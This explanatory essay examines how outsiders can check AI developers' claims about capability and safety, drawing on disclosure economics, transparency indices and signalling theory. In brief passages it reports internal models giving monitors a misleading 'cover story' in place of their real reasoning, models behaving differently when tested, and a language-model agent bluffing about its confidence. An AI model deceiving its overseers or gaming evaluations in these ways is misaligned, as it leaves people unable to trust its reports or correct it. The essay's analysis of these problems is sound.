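# Verifying AI developers' claims about capabilities and safety that outsiders cannot check

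## What outsiders cannot check, and why

AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, make public claims about what their models can do, how dangerous they are and how well their safeguards work. These claims are hard for outsiders to check because an unreleased model runs only on the developer's own machines, and the developer holds the training data, the test results and the records of what went wrong. Customers, investors and governments still act on the claims, as do rival developers, who compete for the same customers, staff, investors or political influence.

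For example, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports the company's internal scores on a measure called log-perplexity. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, on average, so lower is better. The text was a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and at around 0.76 OpenAI's models began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The chart of these scores extends to an internal model that OpenAI had not released.

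To check the last point on the chart, a rival would need both the text and the model, and OpenAI holds both. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran the same test set on a model of its own and published a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*. The score shows how Microsoft's model does on OpenAI's test, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's own numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. Neither could settle the question without access to the models.

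### Claims that evidence can reach

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report by authors from thirty institutions, including OpenAI, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It calls on developers to move from ethical principles, which bind nobody, to verifiable claims. The report frames this task through four questions, one each from a user, a regulator, an academic and a developer. The developer asks how to verify that competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage". A developer who cannot verify this has a reason to cut corners too, and the report warns of a "race to the bottom" in which developers sacrifice safety for speed.

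"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) attributes the difficulty of verifying developers' claims to the complexity of AI systems, the number of parties involved, the pace of development and, perhaps most of all, the vagueness of the claims. One of its sample promises is that a developer will act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine a document or test result that would refute that. The report proposes ten mechanisms, from outside audits to secure hardware, but acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all. It focuses on safety, security, fairness and privacy, and mostly leaves aside claims about raw ability, such as Pachocki's.

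Economists distinguish hard evidence from cheap talk. Hard evidence is evidence that a developer can show or withhold but cannot fake, such as a mathematical proof, which a competent mathematician can check without trusting whoever wrote it. Cheap talk is a statement that has no downside for the speaker and that the listener cannot check, such as a remark that the next model will astonish everyone. Pachocki's scores fit neither term well. Outsiders cannot check them, but publishing them had a downside for OpenAI because, by his own account, it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

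A bluff is a claim that the developer knows is false or unsupported but makes anyway, hoping that nobody will test it. An honest error is not a bluff, even if the number is badly wrong. A challenge is any public response that disputes a claim, and Ord challenged a claim by argument. A test is a challenge that produces new evidence, such as a rerun, a replication or an inspection.

### Five kinds of claim

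Developers make five kinds of claims, and different evidence is relevant to each. A test score, for example, depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

| Kind of claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test score | A rerun with the same model, questions and harness that gives the same result | A rerun that gives a clearly different result | The developer, and whoever owns the test questions |
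| An ability of an unreleased model | One genuine demonstration, with a record of human help and failed attempts | Nothing conclusive; exposing a staged demonstration removes the evidence but leaves the possibility | The developer, though outsiders can check some finished outputs |
| A danger said to justify restricted access | A demonstration of the harmful ability before witnesses whom outsiders trust | Nothing conclusive; wide testing that finds no such ability weakens the claim | The developer and the few it admits |
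| A safety claim | No single result; many failed attacks and a sound argument raise confidence | One broken safeguard (if the claim was that it holds), or serious harm that the developer had ruled out | The developer, and in part anyone who can attack a released model |
| Internal conduct or inputs | Logs, chip and power records, consistent staff testimony | Records or testimony that contradict the claim | The developer, its suppliers and its staff |

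In October 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, told staff that a new Microsoft base model outperformed the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Business Insider, reported in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) that Microsoft had made the comparison in confidence, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. Hardly anyone else could repeat the comparison. About five weeks later, a score of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set put Microsoft's model (apparently the same one) roughly level with its competitor, a less flattering result than the one staff had heard. The two results can both be right because the tests differed. Suleyman himself has warned that scores from different developers are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

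*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check such a proof line by line without access to the model. However, they cannot tell from the proof how many attempts failed first or how much the mathematician contributed. They would need this information, which Anthropic holds, to judge Claude's ability.

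Mills's article was mainly about danger. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely to the public, and some insiders would keep future ones for use inside the companies. Developers have cited danger before as a reason for restricting models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Records of the internal tests in which control failed would strongly support the sources' account, and the companies have those records. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot weigh what each of them saw. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is very powerful, and investors may give more weight to its power than to the danger.

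Safety claims often come in a risk report, a developer's written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. Anthropic's report of August 2026 covered, among other things, the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. After reading a private version, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, as quoted by Markus Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2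 overall". The public statement matched the central estimate but left out this doubt, which is what readers most need to judge the margin of safety.

Claims about inputs concern the chips, data and money that went into a model. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, Microsoft says it completed the first and largest stage of training in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That comes to about 14.6 million chip-hours, which cluster logs and power records could confirm. Checking Suleyman's further claim that OpenAI had used four times as much computing power would also require OpenAI's records. Claims about conduct are harder to check because they concern habits rather than quantities. Catherina Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic,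 as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models that developers use in-house. Customers would not notice whether those safeguards were in place.

### Presence and absence

Several cells of the table contain "nothing conclusive" or "no single result" because no number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks an ability. A better prompt, a better harness or more computing time might still bring it out, and one genuine demonstration would prove that the ability exists.

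Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces a working cyberattack once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes. If the developer releases the model and hostile users try a million times, they should expect around a hundred. The tester's result was accurate, but it supports only the conclusion that attempts of that sort rarely work, not that the model lacks the ability.

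Claims about a model can be hard to check even with full access to it. Pachocki expects new abilities as log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. Mills's sources described internal models that gave human monitors a misleading "cover story" in place of their real reasoning. If a model can behave differently when tested, a failed attempt to elicit a behavior is weaker evidence that the model is incapable of it.

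The burden of proof differs between capability and safety claims. A developer can prove that its model has an ability by demonstrating it, if it is willing to. A rival who has access to the model and fails to reproduce the ability has not disproved the claim, since the developer can always reply that the rival used the wrong settings. For safety, a developer can never fully prove that a safeguard is unbreakable, but an outsider can disprove the claim by breaking the safeguard once.

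### Why developers withhold evidence

A developer may withhold evidence even when its claim is true. Brundage, Avin and their colleagues accepted that developers can be justified in doing so to protect commercial secrets or personal information, or to keep other people from misusing a system. A detailed demonstration that a model can find security holes may amount to instructions for exploiting them, and full documentation of a safeguard helps anyone trying to get around it.

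Trade secrets limited what METR could publish about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it studied for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff, but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that progress on well-defined tasks was running at about twice its earlier pace, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both he and METR acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic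 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) concludes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

An assessment also takes money and the time of senior staff on both sides. Disclosure can make a test useless. If OpenAI published the code it uses as test text for its perplexity scores, anyone could train a model on it, and the test would stop measuring prediction of unseen text. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that antitrust law can also limit competitors' sharing of commercially sensitive plans, even when they want to be open with each other.

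These are all legitimate reasons for withholding evidence, but a developer with no evidence could give them too. When a developer says "we cannot release that for security reasons", an outsider cannot tell from that statement alone whether the evidence exists.

### Who acts on the claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits, argues that users, investors, insurers and policymakers all need to know whether promised safeguards exist. A hospital or bank needs this information to decide whether to give a model access to its records, and an insurer needs it to price the harm a model might do. Investors need it to value the company, which a claim of exceptional ability could make more attractive to them and a claim of exceptional danger less so. On the day Mills's article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their flotation price for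 the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, though the report doesn't show that the article caused the fall.

Legislators also responded within hours. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Neither could inspect the models, and both were responding to descriptions of them from unnamed people.

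Rivals use the claims to decide how fast to develop their own models. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, which none of them would cross until they can monitor their models better. He has not yet named a first limit. A developer that stops at an agreed limit gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, so it will want to know whether the others have stopped too. If each company measures its own models on its own private text, one that has passed the limit can still report a score within it. Suleyman has promised to report Microsoft's progress on a test set that Microsoft and OpenAI both hold back from training, so the two companies would at least be using the same test. OpenAI still could not tell from the results whether Microsoft had measured its best model.

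## What developers disclose and what their silence shows

Microsoft's promise to report its progress on a shared test set helps OpenAI only if OpenAI can work out when Microsoft would report a bad result. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, with separate models for cheap talk and for the disclosure of hard evidence. Much of what developers publish mixes cheap talk with hard evidence.

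### Talk that costs nothing

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk carries less information the more the speaker's and listener's interests differ. When their interests differ enough, it carries none. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) calls this "babbling".

Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the developer knows the figure, and it wants customers to believe the model is 10 points better than it is, but no more than that, because disappointed customers ask for refunds. Exact numbers from the developer are then useless. A developer at 60 would claim 70, customers would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would start claiming 80.

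Customers can still learn something from vaguer words. Suppose developers below 30 call their model "decent" and developers above 30 call theirs "excellent". Customers take "decent" to mean 15 on average and "excellent" to mean 65. A developer at exactly 30 wants customers to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. Every other developer prefers the word for its own range, so none gains by switching.

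More generally, if the developer wants to seem b points better than it is, the dividing line t must satisfy t + b = t/2 + 25, where the right-hand side is the midpoint between the two beliefs. That gives t = 50 − 2b. The line falls to zero when b reaches 25, and from there on every developer says "excellent" and customers learn nothing. A developer that wants the highest possible valuation has a b well above 25.

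Reputation helps somewhat, since a speaker who expects to be around next year has a reason to protect its credibility. But this has a limit in Arghal and colleagues' own model, where an AI agent reports its confidence and a user decides whether to hand over the task. A user who believes the agent is honest will put a failure down to bad luck, so the agent can bluff without harming its reputation for honesty. When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chances, it claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. These reports eliminated 68 per cent of the gains from delegating. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a sophisticated user could not have recovered it. The study concerns software talking to a user, not a company talking to the public, but customers who hear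 "excellent" are in much the same position, because they can discount the word and still not know which models are at 35 and which at 95.

### Why hard evidence should come out anyway

When developers can offer hard evidence, a listener can learn something if they don't. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose that every developer has a test result it cannot fake, again scored from 0 to 100, that publishing is free, and that everybody knows the result exists.

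If all the developers stay silent, customers assume each is average and rate it at 50. A developer at 90 loses 40 points by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50. Customers then infer that any silent developer is below 50 and rate it at 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now gain by publishing, and once they do, customers rate the remaining silent developers at 12.5, then at 6.25 after the next round. The process ends only at zero, where the worst developer gains nothing by staying silent.

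Economists call this unravelling. If it worked fully, nobody would have to force developers to disclose anything. In their literature review in *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) note that the result depends on evidence being easy to provide and cheap to verify. In practice, verification costs money and many qualities can't be verified at all.

Suppose that publishing costs k points, in staff time or in secrets given away. If every developer below some line t stays silent, customers rate silence at t/2. A developer exactly on the line gets t − k by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and it must be indifferent between them:

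t − k = t/2, so t = 2k.

When k = 10, developers below 20, the bottom 20 per cent, stay silent. A developer at 20 that publishes is left with 10 after subtracting k, the same value customers assume for a silent developer. When k = 50, the threshold rises to 100 and nobody publishes.

This example assumes that every developer loses the same amount by publishing. In AI, the leaders may lose the most, because competitors can learn the most from their results. A developer at 90 that would lose 85 points' worth of secrets by publishing would be left with only 5. If there are few developers like it, staying silent would still be worth about 10, so it would stay silent, as the worst developers do.

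### Silence when there may be nothing to show

A developer may also be silent because it has no evidence, a possibility that Ronald Dye modelled in 1985. Publishing is free again in this illustration, but half of the developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't.

Take 200 developers. A hundred have no evidence, and their quality averages 50. The other hundred have evidence and are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so t of them fall below the line t and hide their results, and those t developers average t/2. Customers can't tell the two groups apart and rate every silent developer at the average of the whole pool:

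(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t).

A developer at the cutoff t must be indifferent between showing t and receiving this average. Setting the two equal gives 5,000 + t²/2 = 100t + t², which simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is t = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.

So developers with evidence of quality below about 41 hide it. Customers rate every silent developer at about 41, which is too low for the hundred that have no evidence and too high for those hiding it, who average about 21. If only a tenth of developers lacked evidence, by the same calculation those with evidence of quality below about 24 would still hide it.

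This suggests a modest remedy, which is to require developers to state which tests they have run, even if they don't give the results. A developer that had run tests could then no longer pass for one that had run none, and unravelling could start again.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

All of this assumes that listeners treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested that assumption experimentally in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for an accurate guess, while senders earned more for a high one. The researchers also asked players what they expected the other side to do.

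Contrary to the theory, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The theory predicts that receivers will guess 1 whenever a sender says nothing, and that only a sender holding a 1 will have no reason to disclose. How much senders withheld depended closely on what they thought receivers would guess, and on average they were right about this. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out.

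Some developers will stay silent even if only a minority of customers are this credulous. Suppose a quarter of customers rate any silent developer at 50 while the rest reason correctly. A silent developer then gets an average rating of ¼ × 50 + ¾ × t/2, and setting that equal to t gives a cutoff of t = 20. A publication cost of 10 produced the same cutoff, so someone who saw only that the bottom fifth were silent couldn't tell whether the reason was the cost of publishing or the credulity of customers.

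Buyers of AI systems tend to lack feedback, since they rarely find out later what a developer chose not to publish. An article on VoxEU, which publishes economists' research for a general audience, concludes that policymakers "should help customers to understand the sound of silence". That seems a reasonable lesson for AI too, though we can't infer from a laboratory game with five numbers how investors or professional buyers behave.

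### What developers actually publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of disclosure in AI. University researchers use it to score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to policies on whistleblowers. Foundation models are large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, which Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated as current in October 2026.

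| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies; researchers compiled the other 6 |

The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. In earlier editions, for instance, a company could earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The 2024 average was also high partly because companies published new information in the reports they wrote for the index.

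But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7, out of 23 that the researchers approached. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM down to 14 for xAI and for Midjourney, an image-generation company. If unravelling worked, the companies with the best results would disclose more and the others would have to follow. The researchers assessed five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low rank but see little reward for a high one. The index can't be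 used to test that guess about motives, because it measures how much a company discloses, not how good its model or safety work is. Without a measure of quality, nobody can say whether the silent companies have worse results to hide.

### Late and missing system cards

Some developers have released models without publishing a system card at the same time. A system card is a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 but didn't publish its report, which it calls a model card, until April. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card.

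Researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI that month, including Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Marks conceded that the other large developers, including Anthropic, also had problems with their release practices. Both men had something to gain from the comparison, but anyone could check their central point, that xAI had published no report, without access to the model.

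Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. Readers who had only his word for it faced the problem Dye described. They couldn't tell whether the company had unflattering results, good results it hadn't written up, or very little to write up. xAI published a model card in August.

The index suggests that Grok 4 was not an isolated case. Wan and colleagues gave xAI no points for disclosure about the previous model, Grok 3, either on its risks or on the measures taken in training to reduce them. Google's Gemini 2.5 got 20 per cent of the available points on risks and 40 per cent on those measures, while Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 each got 60 per cent on risks and 80 per cent on the measures.

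### Whether published tests support the conclusions

A system card published on time can still omit information readers need to check its conclusions. Most developers publish some test results, but none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model.

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, but 40 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. That means it answered only 40 of the 60 unfamiliar questions correctly, or 67 per cent. The published score of 80 would be accurate but would overstate how well the model handles new problems, and readers couldn't correct for this without knowing how many of the questions were in the training data.

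The index has four indicators on capabilities: whether the developer lists the abilities it trained for, publishes test results, releases the code and prompts needed to rerun the tests, and reports how much the test data overlaps with the training data. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each satisfied only one. IBM and AI21 Labs satisfied all but the last, so outsiders can in principle repeat their capability tests.

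Disclosure is worse for safeguards. A typical argument for releasing a powerful model is that it could do harm on its own but safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That argument depends on how well the safeguards work, yet no company, including IBM, released what an outsider would need to rerun its safeguard tests. The published results may well be correct, but readers have to take them on trust.

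Developers can also report only part of a result, as Anthropic did when it left its doubt about the pace of its research out of the public risk report. Choosing the best of several benchmark runs is a related practice. One would expect such selection where outsiders can check some claims but not others, and omitting information lets a developer avoid stating anything false. In experiments with AI agents, Mahmud and colleagues found that senders shifted between fabricating, exaggerating and omitting as the checks on their claims changed.

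A similar gap appears among AI systems that carry out scientific research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 of them and found that 83 per cent had released their code but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. These releases aren't developers' system cards, but they suggest that counting documents can mislead, because a developer can publish a great deal and still withhold the part that would let someone catch a mistake.

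### Laxity or legitimate secrecy

Developers have good reasons for some of this silence. They are most secretive about training data and computing power. Copyright holders are suing several developers over their data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so a frank list of sources could be very expensive. The large developers are trying to outspend one another on computing power, and Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most of it disclose the least. That fits the earlier example of a leader that loses more than it gains by publishing.

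Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, because companies under broadly similar pressure disclose very different amounts. IBM, admittedly an easy case, earned every available point for disclosing the inputs to its model, while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points on inputs as the rest. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

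The developer said one of its models cost about $10 million to build, so it probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than a frontier company.

Companies' excuses for not taking part are weaker. One told the researchers that this type of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although those companies score highest. Another said it was too busy to prepare a report. That work is a real burden, but a small one for a company that trains foundation models.

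A better way to tell secrecy from laxity is to look at information that would be of little use to a competitor or an attacker. The index has a group of indicators on monitoring after release, such as whether outsiders can report flaws and whether the developer promises not to sue researchers who look for them in good faith. A reporting channel is useless unless people know about it, so a developer has no reason to keep it secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on the whole group. None of the four submitted its own report, and the researchers may have missed something, but they sent every company its draft scores to correct. Anthropic didn't submit a report either, yet it earned more than half of the points.

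When a developer publishes a model card late, laxity or haste seems a better explanation than confidentiality. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, so trade secrets are unlikely to have prevented it from publishing the same card in July. Removing sensitive details takes time, but a developer can do that before the launch. The case for confidentiality is stronger for training data and computing power.

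What outsiders should ask for depends on whether a developer is withholding accurate information or doesn't have it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure, such as a legal duty to publish, can deal with trade secrecy but not with a model that recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. The developer of such a model may publish everything it has and still mislead readers, because it has been misled by its own results.

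## Costly acts as evidence of a developer's intentions

Besides how a model behaves, customers and governments want to know whether its developer will put safety first when that costs money. Test results can't show this, so outsiders look at what the developer has given up for safety.

A costly signal is an act that distinguishes one kind of developer from another because the other kind would find it too costly to copy. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can convey that their technology and methods are good for society. Rosenstock argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot show ethical intent on their own. They could do so only if the developers who make them also behaved better than the rest, and a careless developer can post a list of principles as easily as a careful one. A costly act is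 harder to fake, but Rosenstock warns that it may also be too costly for a company that has to compete.

### How long a developer must wait

The economist Michael Spence worked out when such signals succeed in 1973, using job applicants who study to show employers that they are able. His reasoning also applies to a developer that delays a model. Suppose that some developers are cautious and others reckless, and that outsiders can't tell them apart. A month's delay costs either kind 4 in lost revenue. The cautious developer spends the month on safety work that it values at 2, so its net cost is 2. The reckless developer puts no value on that work and bears the full 4. Being trusted is worth 12 to either of them. (These numbers, like the others in this section's examples, are illustrations.)

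Write V for the value of being trusted, c_S and c_R for the monthly costs to the cautious and the reckless developer, and t for the length of the delay in months. The cautious developer is willing to wait if V − c_S·t is at least zero. The reckless developer gains nothing by copying it if V − c_R·t is zero or less. Together these give

V/c_R ≤ t ≤ V/c_S.

Suppose trust is worth V = 12 to a developer, and each month of delay costs a cautious developer c_S = 2 and a reckless one c_R = 4. A delay then distinguishes the two only if it lasts between 3 and 6 months. A four-month delay would cost the cautious developer 8, which is less than trust is worth, and the reckless one 16, so only the cautious developer would wait. A two-month delay would cost the reckless developer only 8, so it would wait too, and outsiders would learn nothing from the delay. A seven-month delay would cost even the cautious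 developer 14, more than trust is worth.

The length of a convincing delay depends on how much the developer gains from being trusted. If an upcoming stock-market flotation doubles the value of being trusted to 24, the delay must last between 6 and 12 months, so a four-month delay that was convincing before is now too short.

If waiting costs cautious and reckless developers the same amount, delay cannot separate them, because no length of delay gives only one of them a reason to wait. If each month costs 3, for example, both would accept any delay shorter than four months, neither would accept a longer one, and at exactly four months both would be indifferent between waiting and not waiting.

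A delay can also fail as evidence if it benefits the developer. Suppose that publicity about a mysterious unreleased model is worth 1 a month to either developer. The net monthly costs of waiting fall to 1 and 3, and the range of delays that distinguishes the two developers becomes 4 to 12 months, so a three-month delay is no longer enough. If the publicity is worth 4 a month, waiting costs the reckless developer nothing, and it will match a delay of any length.

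Nobody outside a developer knows these values. For a real act, outsiders can try to establish what it cost the developer, who can confirm that cost, and what else the developer stood to gain.

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have studied the same problem in relations between states. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished between tying one's hands and sinking costs, and Quek later added instalment costs and reducible costs. The four signals differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

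| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Whether later conduct changes the bill | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to pause training |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | A large testing facility |
| Instalment cost | Later, often in a stream | No | Upkeep of a system that tracks the use of chips |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, good conduct earns some of it back | A deposit that it forfeits if it breaks a safety rule |

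Several of these examples come from a policy brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which applies the four kinds of costly signal to AI. CSET also counts spending on more interpretable models as a reducible cost. It defines a costly signal as a statement or act for which the sender is penalised if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever it does next. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that audiences can misread a signal if they don't know the context.

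The fullest recent treatment, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), concludes that sunk costs are poor evidence of a state's intentions. It asks how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state has more to gain from this reassurance than a restrained one, because it can lull its adversaries until it is strong enough to attack. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state incurs them whether or not it attacks.

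If trust in the delay example is worth 30 to the reckless developer and still 12 to the cautious one, the delay would have to last at least 7.5 months to deter the reckless developer, but the cautious one would accept no more than 6. Once trust is worth more than 24 to the reckless developer, no delay can deter it without also deterring the cautious one.

Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on later conduct, such as money in escrow that a state loses if it breaks its commitment. Even these costs may be too small, because the gains from overwhelming power could far exceed any deposit. They also point out that a state's intentions can change when its leaders do, so a signal that was true when sent may not stay true.

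The model is about states, and only part of it applies to companies. A developer's management can change too, and going public brings in shareholders who may want different things. Money that a company lost last year doesn't change what it would gain by cutting corners next year. But a company answers to courts, customers and staff who can resign, and it will normally still need them after its next release, whereas a dominant state might need nobody. Outsiders can therefore learn more from a company's sunk costs than from a state's, as long as the company doesn't expect its next AI model to free it from those constraints.

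### Four months with Mythos

In October 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime a limited group of partners used them for cyberdefence. In a reply to a critic, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced on his blog, thezvi, Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

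The release date is public, and the partners know when they got access, but only Anthropic's own records and staff can establish that it had the model in February. The cost is even vaguer. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) notes that Amodei gave no figure for the lost revenue or for the risk avoided. It adds that the June release was partial, with the public getting Fable 5, a model of the same class with strict safeguards, and a small number of partners getting Mythos 5 with some restrictions lifted.

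A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it for its own research, which would reduce what it loses by waiting. It would also lose less if it didn't have enough chips to run the model for the public. There is no evidence that either factor explains Anthropic's decision, but an outsider would have to rule out both before inferring caution from the four-month wait.

Withholding a model signals the model's strength as well as the developer's restraint, so a developer can bluff by withholding a weak one. Suppose a strong model would earn 10 a month, a weak one would earn 1, and a reputation for having a dangerously strong model is worth 20 to its developer. Withholding the strong model for four months costs 40 in lost earnings. Withholding the weak one for the same period costs 4, which leaves its developer 16 better off if outsiders cannot inspect the model. The bluff costs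 less than honest restraint, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires.

Outsiders must establish that a withheld model is strong before they can treat withholding it as a sacrifice. They have some evidence that Mythos is strong, because outside partners used it and Anthropic later sold a model of the same class, although critics dispute how exceptional Mythos's abilities were. They have no such evidence when a developer withholds a model indefinitely and shows it to nobody. News that a developer is withholding a strong model may also lead its rivals to speed up.

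### Two lists of decisions

Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Calvin criticized the company after the leak of a draft federal bill that it had shared with Congress. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

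Amodei replied with a list of decisions from the past year that he said had lost Anthropic money or political support. The list included the Mythos delay, the company's public clash with the US Department of War in February 2026, and the following choices.

| Decision | Cost to Anthropic | Who can confirm it | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filters on biological questions | Frustrated biologists, and rivals that advertise looser filters | Any user whose harmless question the filters stop | Avoiding blame for an attack |
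| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Lost short-term business | The refused customers, though not the total | Making Claude harder for Chinese developers to copy |
| Support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, and for a government power to block releases | Political attacks | Anyone, from the public record | Influence over rules that also bind rivals |
| Support for limits on chip exports to China | Friction with partners on which Anthropic depends | Those partners | Holding back Chinese rivals |
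| Giving 5 per cent of its shares to a public-benefit fund | The shares, if shareholders approve | Shareholders, from company filings | Goodwill shortly before a flotation |

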